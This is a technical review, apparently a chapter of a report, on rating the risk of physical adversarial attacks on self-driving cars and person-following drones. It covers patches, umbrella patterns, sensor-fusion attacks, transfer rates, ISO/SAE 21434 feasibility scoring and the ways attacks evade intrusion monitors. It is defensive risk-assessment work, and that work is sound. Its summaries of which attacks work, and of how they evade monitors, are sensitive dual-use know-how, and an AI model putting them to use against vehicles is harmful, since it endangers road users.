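The physical tests measured detection and did not include a crash. A lidar on a real vehicle missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setting, neither sensor detected the object at 85–90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the fusion algorithm. The results show that a single object can defeat fusion, but not how often an attacker without that knowledge would succeed on a road.

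A separate emergency braking system might still prevent the collision. Cao and colleagues respond that such systems are imperfect, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Even when an emergency stop succeeds, another vehicle can hit the car from behind.

Five years later, there was still little evidence about sensor fusion under attack. Only seven of the 48 studies in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* examined it, and four of those tried to mislead several sensors in a coordinated way. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed defences that use several sensors, often without testing whether those defences would stop the attack in question.

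The same review includes a new test of fusion. The researchers inserted images of pedestrians and matching lidar points into recorded driving data, and the combined system reported people who were not there. This shows that fusion can accept false data when the camera and lidar data match. The researchers did not build equipment to produce these signals, so the test does not show whether an attacker could do this on a real road, where the false camera and lidar signals would have to align to within about 10–50 milliseconds.

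When rating risk, an assessor could give sensor fusion full credit as a defense against an attack that affects only the camera, if tests on the actual fusion software support it. Fusion deserves less credit against an attack that changes an object's shape, because the change affects both sensors.

### Drones that follow a person

A drone that loses sight of the person it is following can often hover, while a car that misses a stop sign keeps moving towards the junction. But a wrong distance estimate can be more dangerous for the drone, because the drone uses it to decide where to fly.

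The taxonomy contains 3 papers on drones and 18 on cars. In one of the drone papers, patches in the surroundings made drones miss real obstacles and crash, veer off course, or freeze in front of false ones. In another, small images drew a drone away from the person it was tracking. Shen and colleagues report that every attack paper in an earlier survey of general drone security research tested the whole system, but more than half of those attacks used software or communication links.

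Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella attack in flight on commercial drones. These drones keep their distance by holding the target at a constant size in the image. If the pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker report a box half as tall, the drone responds as if the person were twice as far away. For example, a drone following from 12 metres would fly in to 6 metres, where the box regains its original size. If the pattern shrinks the box further as the drone approaches, the drone continues to move closer.

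Xie and colleagues flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without knowledge of the drones' software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 80% |

They treat 9 metres as the range of a net gun and half a metre as close enough for a crash. At 6 metres, it also becomes practical to attack the drone by projecting light into the paired cameras it uses to judge depth and avoid obstacles. The first attack can thus make a second one possible, which an assessor who rates them separately would miss.

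Each drone flew only ten times, so the crash rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 26–88% for the Neo and 44–97% for the HoverAir. The Mini never crashed, but its interval still extends to 31%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini checks its tracking results more carefully than the lighter models. It also started six times further away, so the tests cannot show whether the checking or the distance explains its result.

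Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. In digital tests against tracking models other than the one it was made for, that design scored 18% on average. The digital measure is strict, but an assessor who saw only that score could easily have dismissed an attack that brought two drones within half a metre in most flights. For stop signs, the scores overstated the threat, because attacks that scored highly against the detector had no effect on the car.

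The flights measured distance but not injury, which depends on the drone's weight and speed and on the people below. An ultra-light drone that hits an umbrella may do little harm, while a heavier one that falls into a crowd could kill. The same tracking error can therefore justify very different impact ratings.

### What simulation can and cannot show

Most tests of whole vehicles take place in simulation, where researchers can repeat a crash hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Shen and colleagues put the price of a real self-driving test car at about $250,000.

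To check their simulator's realism, Shen and colleagues compared its stop-sign detections with those from 20 real-world drives. The average correlation was 0.75, so detections in the two settings tended to rise and fall together, but their levels could still differ. If a simulated detector found the sign in 40%, 50% and 60% of frames at three distances and a real one found it in 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation would be perfect. Even so, the simulated car could lose track of a sign that the real car would keep tracking.

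The check also covered only detection, not braking or collisions. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by using detection rates from real video, but their simulation dropped detections at random. Real misses tend to come in groups, so this method could overstate the tracker's protection.

Repeating a simulation does not remove such errors. Cao and colleagues report 100 collisions in 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 96–100% for the collision rate, but only for the simulated car under the simulated conditions. Another 1,000 runs would narrow the interval but would not test whether a real car would behave the same way.

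Small self-driving platforms are a compromise between a simulator and a full-size car. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested several attacks on small camera-guided vehicles, with ten trials of each. Every trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

Most of the attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception used a projector to put false lane markings on the track. This shifted the steering by 0.27 on the vehicle's control scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering commands. The projection hardly changed the processing time, so a monitor that checks only for slow software would probably miss it.

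These vehicles travelled at 1–2 metres per second, used a single camera and had no sensor fusion. At 1.5 metres per second, the formula above gives a hard-braking distance of 19 centimetres, less than a hundredth of the distance at 35 mph. The tests show that a projected pattern can affect steering on real hardware, but they provide little evidence about whether a full-size car would crash. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering, delay and frame rate, not collisions.

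Simulation is most useful for comparisons, such as finding the speed or braking rate at which an attack starts to matter. Engineers can then spend their limited time with a real vehicle on the conditions near that point.

### From vehicle behaviour to harm

A violation rate counts every crossing of the stop line equally, but the harm depends heavily on the car's speed when it gets there. Suppose a car travels at 35 mph and brakes hard as soon as it registers the sign. These are the resulting speeds at the stop line, again ignoring any delay in the software:

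| Distance at which the car registers the sign | Speed at the stop line | Share of original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20.4 m or more | 0 mph | 0% |
| 18 m | 12 mph | 12% |
| 15 m | 18 mph | 26% |
| 10 m | 25 mph | 51% |
| Never | 35 mph | 100% |

Every row except the first counts as a violation, but in a collision the car in the last row has almost four times the kinetic energy of the one that registers the sign at 15 metres. Impact speed, together with the type of collision and whether the car hits a pedestrian or another vehicle, is therefore a better guide to injury than the violation rate.

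Shen and colleagues also record how far the car goes past the line, which helps distinguish a car that stops half a metre past it from one that reaches the middle of the junction. For false obstacles, the useful measurements are how hard the car brakes and how much room the following driver has.

An assessor can use these results to choose a realistic damage scenario for the impact rating. If tests show that a patch delays braking but never prevents it, a full-speed collision may be the wrong scenario. The assessor would still have to consider whether an attacker could choose conditions in which the same delay would do more damage, such as a faster road or a wet day.

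Assessors should estimate the chance of a collision separately from its severity. Suppose a patch makes a car run a stop sign on 80% of passes, and another vehicle is in its way on 5% of those occasions. The chance of a collision is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% per pass. This low probability should not lower the impact rating, which measures how severe a collision would be.

### One attack on many vehicles

An impact rating usually describes what happens to one vehicle and the people around it, but a single sign with an adversarial patch can affect every susceptible car that passes.

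Suppose that 5,000 cars pass a patched stop sign every day and 1% of them use the susceptible model. If the patch makes those cars run the sign on 10% of passes, and one violation in 100 ends in a collision, the illustrative results are:

| Scope | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| One susceptible car, one pass | 0.001 |
| One junction, one day | 0.05 |
| 100 patched junctions, one day | 5 |

A TARA could rate the impact as severe in all three rows, because the scale has no higher level. For less serious effects, a rating based on one car would not reflect the added harm when many cars are affected at once. A false sign that makes one robotaxi stop for a few minutes may deserve a moderate rating for operational harm, but if it stops every robotaxi in a city at once, it could block roads that ambulances need.

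Sharing a model also makes the worst case more likely. If ten equally large fleets each have a 10% chance of being susceptible to a certain patch, then on average 10% of the cars are susceptible, whether or not the fleets use the same model. But the chance that all ten fleets are susceptible is one in ten if they use the same model, and one in ten billion if their models fail independently.

Attacks vary in how well they transfer between models. The altered cone transferred from one fusion algorithm to another with an average success rate of about 75%, but the older attacks on commercial sign recognition mostly failed to transfer. One umbrella pattern worked to some degree on all three commercial drones, while the other patterns worked on none of them.

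Even vehicles with the same software may not all crash. The tests with gentle and hard braking showed that the same detector error can have no effect on one car but make another run the sign.

The impact rating could also include the number of vehicles an attack could affect before the manufacturer corrects the model. In the example above, 50 susceptible cars pass the junction each day and five of them run the sign. If an update takes 30 days, there would be 150 violations at that junction alone. An update within three days would reduce the number to 15, even though the original detector would be just as easy to fool.

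## Rating how hard an attack is to carry out and to detect

ISO/SAE 21434 takes its five effort factors from a standard for evaluating IT products, and analysts have to reinterpret them for a learned component. Knowledge often matters most, because an attack that needs a secret model can score up to 11 points more than one that does not. Attackers can sometimes avoid needing the secret model by developing the attack on public models. The factors leave out detection, so an attack that the vehicle's monitors catch can get the same score as one they miss.

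### The five factors applied to a learned component

An attacker might need circuit diagrams or source code to attack a conventional component. For a learned component, the useful knowledge is the model's structure, trained parameters and training data, and how the vehicle processes camera images before they reach the model. A manufacturer can keep all of this confidential, but every car of the same type carries a copy of the model. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* therefore includes among its typical attackers an analyst who buys a spare unit and studies it in a laboratory without a time limit. It also notes that physical measurements of a chip, such as its power consumption, can expose a machine-learning model's parameters. Extracting a model this way takes skill and equipment, but the attacker needs to do it only once for each model.

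Readers of published results can easily underestimate the expertise an attack requires. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce a published method for making patches that mislead sign recognition (*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*). They had expertise in AI and cybersecurity, full knowledge of the target model and access to the original code. The published description was incomplete, so they had to fix errors and rewrite much of the software. In digital tests, their version had a success rate of 75%, close to the published 78%, but the rate fell to 55% when they changed the set of simulated viewing conditions. When they put a printed patch on a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked. They could not find a reliable way to produce working patches in the limited time they had.

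Other specialists have had more success. For the NDSS tests on commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) had to rebuild three attacks that had no public code, and they consulted the original researchers. On the models the attacks were designed for, two of the rebuilt versions came within about 3 percentage points of the published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate. Both teams would count as experts on the ISO scale, which has no way to record that one of them specialised in attacks on driving systems.

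Most of an attack's elapsed time is people's work, because the computing can be quick. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort of poisoning a road-sign classifier's training data. Training the model with the attack took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer and cut the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 6%. However, they assumed that the attacker could alter half of the training images, and getting that kind of access to a manufacturer's data could take far longer than the training.

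Schröder and Breier also counted 21 steps in the attack and recorded its processor and memory use. They rejected a single value for effort because these measures have no common unit. The ISO points, by contrast, combine different kinds of effort. For example, they assign 4 points to up to a month's work and 4 to specialised equipment. That equivalence is a convention, and a well-funded group in a hurry would weigh the two very differently from a student with time to spare.

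Printed attacks differ little in the equipment they need. Hamon and Junklewitz used an office printer and ordinary A4 paper, although they ran the computations on two professional graphics cards. Attacks that use projected light or lasers need more equipment, and their cost may also deter people from trying them.

The window of opportunity covers access to the place where the attack will happen and to a vehicle on which to test it. Placing a patch on a public sign is easy. Getting a test vehicle is not much harder, since Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented all four of their car models.

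An attacker learns more slowly from a rented car than from a detector in a laboratory. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) limits its attacker to a fixed number of queries (images submitted to the detector), so queries can serve as a measure of effort. That attacker sees the detector's confidence scores, whereas a driver sees only the symbol on the dashboard. In the NDSS tests, the three cars that could read speed limits displayed them only while passing the sign, so each drive gives one yes-or-no answer. As an illustration, 1,000 queries might take a few minutes on a laboratory computer, but at two minutes per drive they would take 33 hours on the road, extra work that adds only 1 point on the ISO scale.

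### How transfer attacks weaken the protection of secrecy

A transfer attack is developed on one model and used against another. If it succeeds, the attacker did not need the confidential knowledge for which the rating gave the vehicle points.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes a patch that researchers designed on two public detectors and tested digitally on a third, SSD. The patch cut SSD's mean average precision to 32.1%, compared with 56.9% for a plain grey patch. When the researchers also used SSD to design the patch, precision fell to between 21.0% and 30.7%, depending on which other detectors they used with it. Access to SSD therefore lowered precision by a further 1 to 11 percentage points, while the patch designed without access had already lowered it by 25 points relative to the grey one. In some cases, keeping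 SSD secret from the attacker would have prevented only a small part of the damage.

Updating a model may not protect it much from attack if the new version resembles the old one. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested attack patches developed on one version of an end-to-end driving model against two variants whose structure partly differed, as it might after a software update. The patches scored 100% on one of the study's two success measures and did about as well on the other as they had when the attacker knew the model fully. All the versions used the same type of network to process images, so the result does not show that the patches would work on an unrelated model.

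Tests on commercial cars found the opposite. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried six patches for each kind of sign, made by combining three attack methods with two public models. They tested these on five pairings of car and sign, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between academic models. The earlier results also did not predict which attacks would work. The method with a published transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while the one with a rate of 18.9%, when developed on one of the two public models, worked every time against one car's stop-sign recognition.

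The 6.7% is the success rate for an attacker who picks one of the six patches at random. An attacker who rents the car and tries all six first would have found a working patch for one of the five pairings, or 20%. Five pairings are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers tested each combination only three times at 5 mph. Still, secrecy protected four of the pairings against these patches but not the fifth, and only testing could have shown which one was vulnerable.

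Tests like these could give a manufacturer the evidence it needs to add points for confidential knowledge. The manufacturer should record the test date, because the next public model might resemble the vehicle's detector more closely.

### How published camera attacks score

In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues applied the ISO method to published attacks on vehicle cameras. They mention 35 attack papers in the text but list 38 in the table of ratings. The figure of 38 is consistent with the rest of the review, which covers 42 security papers, four of them only about defences.

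They rated impact by the harm to safety and to the vehicle's operation, and gave a higher rating to attacks whose result the attacker can control. For feasibility, they used the standard's points for expertise and equipment and its thresholds for the total, but changed the other factors:

- **Knowledge:** a black-box attack scores 0, a grey-box attack 5 and a white-box attack 11.
- **Window of opportunity:** the score depends on the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. It is 0 for up to 100 metres, 1 for up to 10 metres, 4 for up to 1 metre and 10 for up to 10 centimetres. Remote attacks also score 10.
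- **Elapsed time:** they left this factor out, because they considered it misleading for attacks that exploit the properties of hardware.

Thirteen of the 38 attacks are high risk, meaning they have a risk value of 4 or 5. Four score 5 and nine score 4.

| Where the attack takes effect | Attacks | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
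| Camera sensor | 15 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image preparation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application software | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

In the physical-world group, all five high-risk attacks use projected images or light, while the six that use printed images, stickers or specially shaped objects are rated medium or lower. The five light attacks are black-box, whereas the researchers who designed the other six assumed full or partial knowledge of the model. Assuming full knowledge made the original experiments easier to run, but it scores 11 points, which makes the attacks look harder to carry out. The difference in ratings therefore does not mean that light is more dangerous than printed images or objects.

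Suppose, for illustration, that a sticker attack needs an expert (6), specialised equipment (4) and a distance of up to 10 metres (1). As a white-box attack, it scores 22 points, so its feasibility is low. If the attacker can develop the same sticker on a public model and it still works, the attack scores 11 and its feasibility is high. If the impact is major, this change raises the risk value from 2 to 4. An assessor who uses these ratings should therefore check whether later work has shown that the attack transfers.

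Leaving out elapsed time, by contrast, makes attacks look easier. Counting it would add 17 points to any attack that takes between one and six months of work, enough to move it out of the "high" feasibility band. Measuring opportunity by distance works for a laser that someone has to aim at a passing car, but less well for a sticker, because the person who put it up can be far away when the car arrives.

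The formula that Kühr and colleagues print for the risk value contains a mistake. They number the impact and feasibility ratings from 1 to 4, so the largest possible product is 16. The printed version divides the product by 16, rounds the result and then multiplies by 5. Rounding first leaves only 0 or 1, so the formula can produce no risk values except 1 and 5. Their risk matrix fits a version that rounds last:

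*R* = round(5 × *I* × *F* ÷ 16), with a minimum of 1

For severe impact (4) and medium feasibility (3), 5 × 4 × 3 ÷ 16 = 3.75, which rounds to 4, as in the matrix. The printed formula gives 5 because it rounds 4 × 3 ÷ 16 = 0.75 up to 1 before multiplying by 5.

The share of high-risk attacks applies only to the papers reviewed, not to camera attacks in general. The review left out many general-purpose adversarial patches because other surveys already cover them.

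### Adding detection to the risk value

Vehicles can carry monitors that check for signs of an attack, such as inconsistent sensor readings. None of the five effort factors accounts for whether these monitors would detect the attack. The November 2026 lane-keeping study by ud din and Ahmed shows how much this omission can matter. Its attacker changes position data on the car's internal network, and its learned components are five of the intrusion monitors. The study is therefore about network attacks, but its rating method could also apply to attacks on perception.

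As described earlier, replacing confidential design data with recorded network traffic cut the attack's score from 21 points (low feasibility) to 8 (high feasibility) without weakening its effect on the car. The learned monitors largely missed both versions. The researchers set each monitor to raise false alarms on 1% of normal readings, and none raised alarms on more than 2.4% of readings during the attacks.

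They compared the 8-point attack with cruder ones, including a replay attack, which sends the car genuine readings from earlier in the drive. The replay and 8-point attacks score the same on every factor and both have a severe impact, so the standard method gives both a risk value of 5. But one monitor flagged 79% of the readings during the replay attack.

To separate such cases, ud din and Ahmed add a detection term to the standard's example formula:

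*R*(det) = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*, where *E* = 1 − *A*

*A* is the highest alarm rate of any monitor during the attack, so *E* is the share of readings that monitor missed. *I* × *F* is 4 when impact is severe and feasibility is high.

| Attack | Attack potential | Standard risk value | Highest alarm rate | *E* | Risk value with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data built from recorded traffic | 8 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.98 | 4.91 |
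| Replay of earlier readings | 8 | 5 | 79.2% | 0.21 | 1.83 |

The new term is the researchers' proposal, not part of the standard. It lowers the risk value in proportion to the share of readings flagged, but how much the actual risk falls depends on what the car does after an alarm. A car that slows down and alerts the driver after a few alarms could be nearly safe even if the monitor flags only a third of the readings. Even a perfect monitor would not keep the car in its lane if the car only records alarms for later analysis. In another of the tests, an attack that froze the position reading still got a risk value of 2.35, although the best monitor flagged about 6,400 of the 9,600 readings in less than ten seconds.

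The alarm rate also depends on whether the attacker prepared for the monitor. In the drone tests described earlier, a defence caught the original umbrella pattern 61% of the time and the redesigned one 2.8% of the time. If the impact were severe and the feasibility high (both illustrative), the formula would give 2.56 for the original pattern and 4.89 for the redesign. An assessor who tested only the original would have greatly overrated the defence. Redesigning the pattern takes extra work, which should add some points for effort, but the feasibility would drop a band only if the defence made the attack much harder.

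The lane-keeping results come entirely from simulation, with the car travelling at about 20 km/h, and each is an average over three runs with different random noise. The researchers rated impact by lane departure alone, counting any departure longer than a second as severe, even though the simulation had no other traffic and no collision. In the ISO criteria that Kühr and colleagues reproduce, a severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries. A lane departure could be fatal in oncoming traffic at 80 km/h but may injure nobody in an empty lane at 20 km/h.

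The one-second limit decided at least one rating. An attack that blocked the position data kept the car outside its lane for 1.02 seconds, so it was rated severe. A few hundredths of a second less would have made it major and lowered the standard risk value from 5 to 4. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rating how hard attacks are to detect distinguishes otherwise identical ones than that any of them should have a risk value of 5.

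### How ratings become outdated

A feasibility rating describes the effort an attack requires at the time of the assessment, but cars can stay in service for well over a decade. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* recommends rating the effort needed by someone who copies a known procedure, unless there is evidence that each new unit requires fresh work. It also lists events that should prompt a reassessment, such as a change in the vehicle's architecture or the publication of an attack on a type of component the vehicle uses. For a learned component, it would also be sensible to reassess when a model similar to the vehicle's own is released publicly.

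Better AI tools could have a similar effect, even if nobody publishes a new attack, by reducing the time and expertise that existing attacks require. The clearest recent evidence is a 24 November statement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable AI models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker could not already obtain.

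Other NCSC statements from late 2026 are consistent with this. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. Three weeks before the November report, the agency's chief executive warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "once unimaginable", according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

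All of this evidence concerns computer networks, not vehicle perception. An AI agent can try thousands of network addresses entirely in software, whereas a patch on a road sign has to work in sunlight, at an angle and through a particular camera. The evidence that AI reduces the time and cost of an attack is also clearer than the evidence that it reduces the expertise needed for a new kind of attack.

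Some of the work of making an adversarial patch is ordinary software work. Missing documentation and faulty code caused much of Hamon and Junklewitz's delay, and current AI tools handle both well. Their other difficulties came from printing the patches, placing them accurately and coping with changes in camera angle. An AI tool may suggest improvements, but someone still has to print each version and test it in front of a camera.

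An assessor can check how sensitive a rating is to expertise and elapsed time without forecasting what AI tools will do. The illustrative examples below lower both factors by one level and keep the others the same. Expertise drops from expert to proficient, and elapsed time drops from up to six months to up to one month, or from up to one month to up to one week.

| Illustrative attack | Points now | Points after the change |
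|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign patch, a month's work, confidential knowledge | 18 (medium) | 12 (high) |
| Stop-sign patch, a month's work, public knowledge | 11 (high) | 5 (high) |
| Printed attack that takes six months to develop, public knowledge | 24 (low) | 8 (high) |
| Attack with bespoke equipment and difficult access, a month's work, public knowledge | 27 (very low) | 21 (low) |

The six-month attack changes most because it crosses the largest step on the ISO time scale. A low rating based on months of expert work therefore needs frequent review. A low rating based on difficult access or special equipment should stay valid longer, since software does little to change those requirements. The patch with public knowledge has become easier to make, but its rating stays the same because it was already in the highest band.

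How often to repeat the check is a matter of judgement. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to computer networks only to 2028, and a car approved in 2026 could still be on the road in 2038. Manufacturers could also replace some of the guesswork with measurement by repeating Hamon and Junklewitz's exercise every year with the latest AI tools and recording the hours it takes to get a working patch. Analysts would then have a measured value for elapsed time and could see how quickly it was falling.

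## Estimating whether anyone would use the attack

An easy attack may never happen. Someone has to gain from misleading a vehicle, and has to prefer an adversarial attack to cruder ways of getting the same result. Both conditions affect the expected number of attempts:

attempts per year = people with a motive × share who act on it × share who choose this method

Suppose 1,000 people in a city resent robotaxis and 2% of them act on it once a year. If one in 100 of those 20 people uses an adversarial patch, the city can expect one attempt every five years. If a ready-made patch design raises that share to one in ten, the city can expect two attempts a year. The feasibility of the attack mainly affects the share who use a patch, and is little help in estimating how many people resent robotaxis.

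### Who would gain from misleading a vehicle

*Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) divides attackers into rational and malicious. Rational attackers seek a profit, which makes their targets and methods easier to predict. Malicious attackers want to do harm, with no personal gain. The model counts people who alter road signs "for fun" as malicious, although they may not intend any harm.

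A finer division shows how much the possible gains differ. Most of the examples below are hypothetical:

| Attacker | Possible gain | How misleading a vehicle could help | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, attention | A car stops for something that is not there | Standing in front of the car |
| Thief | Cargo, or the vehicle itself | A delivery vehicle halts, or a drone flies within reach | Blocking the road |
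| Fraudster | Compensation or extortion money | A car brakes suddenly and someone claims an injury | Faking a collision on foot |
| Protester or business rival | Publicity, disruption | False signs bring robotaxis to a halt | Traffic cones |
| State | Harm to a chosen person, disruption | One particular car misses a stop sign | Conventional weapons, attacks on computer networks |

Monteuuis and colleagues describe a simpler alternative for the fraudster, in which a pedestrian fakes a collision to extort money from the driver or the car company. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has repeatedly used traffic cones to trap Waymo robotaxis. His motive is unclear, but his car is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers at Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

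An attacker's goal also determines which adversarial attack is suitable. *SLAP* (2020), which studies attacks that project light onto stop signs, considers an attacker who wants to harm the occupants of one particular car. A patch would suit that attacker badly because it would affect every passing car and soon make passengers suspicious, whereas a projector can be switched on only for the target. A prankster who doesn't care which car reacts has no reason to set up a projector.

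### Why simpler methods often win

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) applies this reasoning to the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Knocked-over signs are common enough that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

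The same paper considers an adversarial licence plate that traffic cameras misread. People can review the photographs, so a misread plate might only lead a person to look more closely. A driver who wants to avoid a fine would do better with a method that also stops people from reading the plate, such as covering it with mud.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a similar case about published attacks in general. They examined eight supposedly real-world examples and found that an attacker would have no good reason to carry out several of them. One was a patterned hat that stops a face recognition system from recognising the wearer. The hat worked much less well on other systems, and its odd pattern could draw the attention the wearer wanted to avoid.

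There is some evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws this conclusion and presents three case studies from practice. Gradients are calculations that show how to change an input to increase a model's error, and most optimised attacks depend on them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds, citing Apruzzese, that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

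This evidence comes from computer systems. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against attacks on road vehicles, because investigators might never identify one. They can mistake an adversarial sticker for graffiti and the car's mistake for an ordinary detector error.

The argument also fails when the crude method does not achieve the attacker's goal. A bag over a stop sign affects human drivers too, and someone will soon remove it. An attacker who wants only automated cars to fail, or wants the effect to last for weeks, has a reason to use a patch. Raff and colleagues consider it realistic that someone with partial or no inside knowledge would try to mislead a finished model, but they consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage.

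Crude and adversarial methods can also overlap. For example, a flat poster of a person can make a car stop, and the poster needs no optimisation.

### How Chakraborty and Chen score eight types of attack

Chakraborty and Chen made what they describe as the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on self-driving cars. They reviewed 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023, all on attacks against perception that need no access to the car's internal systems, and sorted the attacks into eight types. They then worked through the steps an attacker would have to take and identified seven metrics that could affect the choice of attack:

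- the attacker's knowledge of the system
- effectiveness, usually the attack success rate
- robustness to changes in weather, light and other conditions
- deployability, or how little effort the attack takes to set up
- stealthiness, or how hard the set-up is to notice
- the attacker's cost
- evaluation level, meaning whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle

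The initial assessment scores only deployability, stealthiness and cost. High deployability or stealthiness gets 1, medium gets 2/3 and low gets 1/3. Cost is scored in reverse, so a low cost gets 1. The risk score is the product of the three values. For camouflage that covers a whole vehicle, deployability and stealthiness are medium and cost is low, so the score is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

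| Attack type | Risk score | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost (low = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 0.67 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Camouflage covering an object | 0.44 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Projected light | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Laser or infrared light | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
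| Sound | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Printed images rank first because anyone with a printer can make one and disguise it as a roadside advertisement. A patch is slightly easier to notice because its pattern looks like visual noise. Chakraborty and Chen recommend that developers and policymakers focus on the top three attack types.

They call the scores subjective and the assessment an initial trial, and note that finding the actual values would require a user study. They also planned to add the other four metrics and a more data-driven way of scoring, but they do not appear to have published either by early December 2026.

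### Why the scores are not probabilities

Chakraborty and Chen define the risk of an attack *A* as the probability that an attacker uses it, given its metrics *R*₁ to *Rₙ*. They treat the metrics as independent and calculate:

*P*(*A* | *R*₁, …, *Rₙ*) = *P*(*A* | *R*₁) × … × *P*(*A* | *Rₙ*)

Independence does not justify this formula. If the metrics are independent of one another, both in general and among the attacks that people use, Bayes' rule gives:

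*P*(*A* | *R*₁, …, *Rₙ*) = *P*(*A* | *R*₁) × … × *P*(*A* | *Rₙ*) ÷ *P*(*A*)ⁿ⁻¹

The missing term is the base rate *P*(*A*), the probability that someone uses the attack before the assessor knows anything about its metrics. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and each of three favourable metrics alone would raise it to 2%. The correct result is 0.02³ ÷ 0.01² = 8%. Simply multiplying the three 2% probabilities gives 0.0008%, which is 10,000 times too low. It is also below the 1% base rate, even though each metric makes the attack more likely.

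The assigned values cannot be probabilities either. If high deployability gave a probability of 1, every highly deployable attack would be certain to happen, whatever its other properties, yet patches and 3D objects have high deployability and score 0.67 and 0.33. The printed image's score of 1 does not mean that someone is certain to use one, and the scores do not refer to any time period.

The assumption that cost, portability and visibility are independent is also doubtful. A laser rig is expensive, hard to carry and easy to see largely because of the same equipment, so the formula penalises the attack three times for that equipment.

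The values make more sense as weights in an index of how attractive an attack is. Multiplying every score by the same base rate would not change the ranking of the eight types. But the base rate would reflect motive, and there is little reason to expect equal motives for all eight. None of the seven metrics covers what the attacker would gain.

### Which ranks hold when the values change

Recalculating the scores shows how much the ranking depends on the chosen values. The first three columns of results use different values for favourable, medium and unfavourable ratings. The last two keep the original values but leave out one metric.

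| Attack type | 1, 2/3, 1/3 (original) | 1, 0.9, 0.85 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | Without cost | Without stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Camouflage | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3D object | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Projection, laser, sound | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

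If all three metrics use the same set of values, only camouflage and 3D objects can swap ranks. Camouflage scores the square of the medium value and a 3D object scores the unfavourable value, so the 3D object moves into the top three when the unfavourable value is larger than the medium value squared. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the two tie at 0.25.

The gaps between the scores are much less stable than their order. A printed image scores 27 times as high as a laser with the original values, 1.6 times as high with those in the second column and 1,000 times as high with those in the third. A policymaker could use the scores to decide what to examine first, but not to divide a budget in proportion to them.

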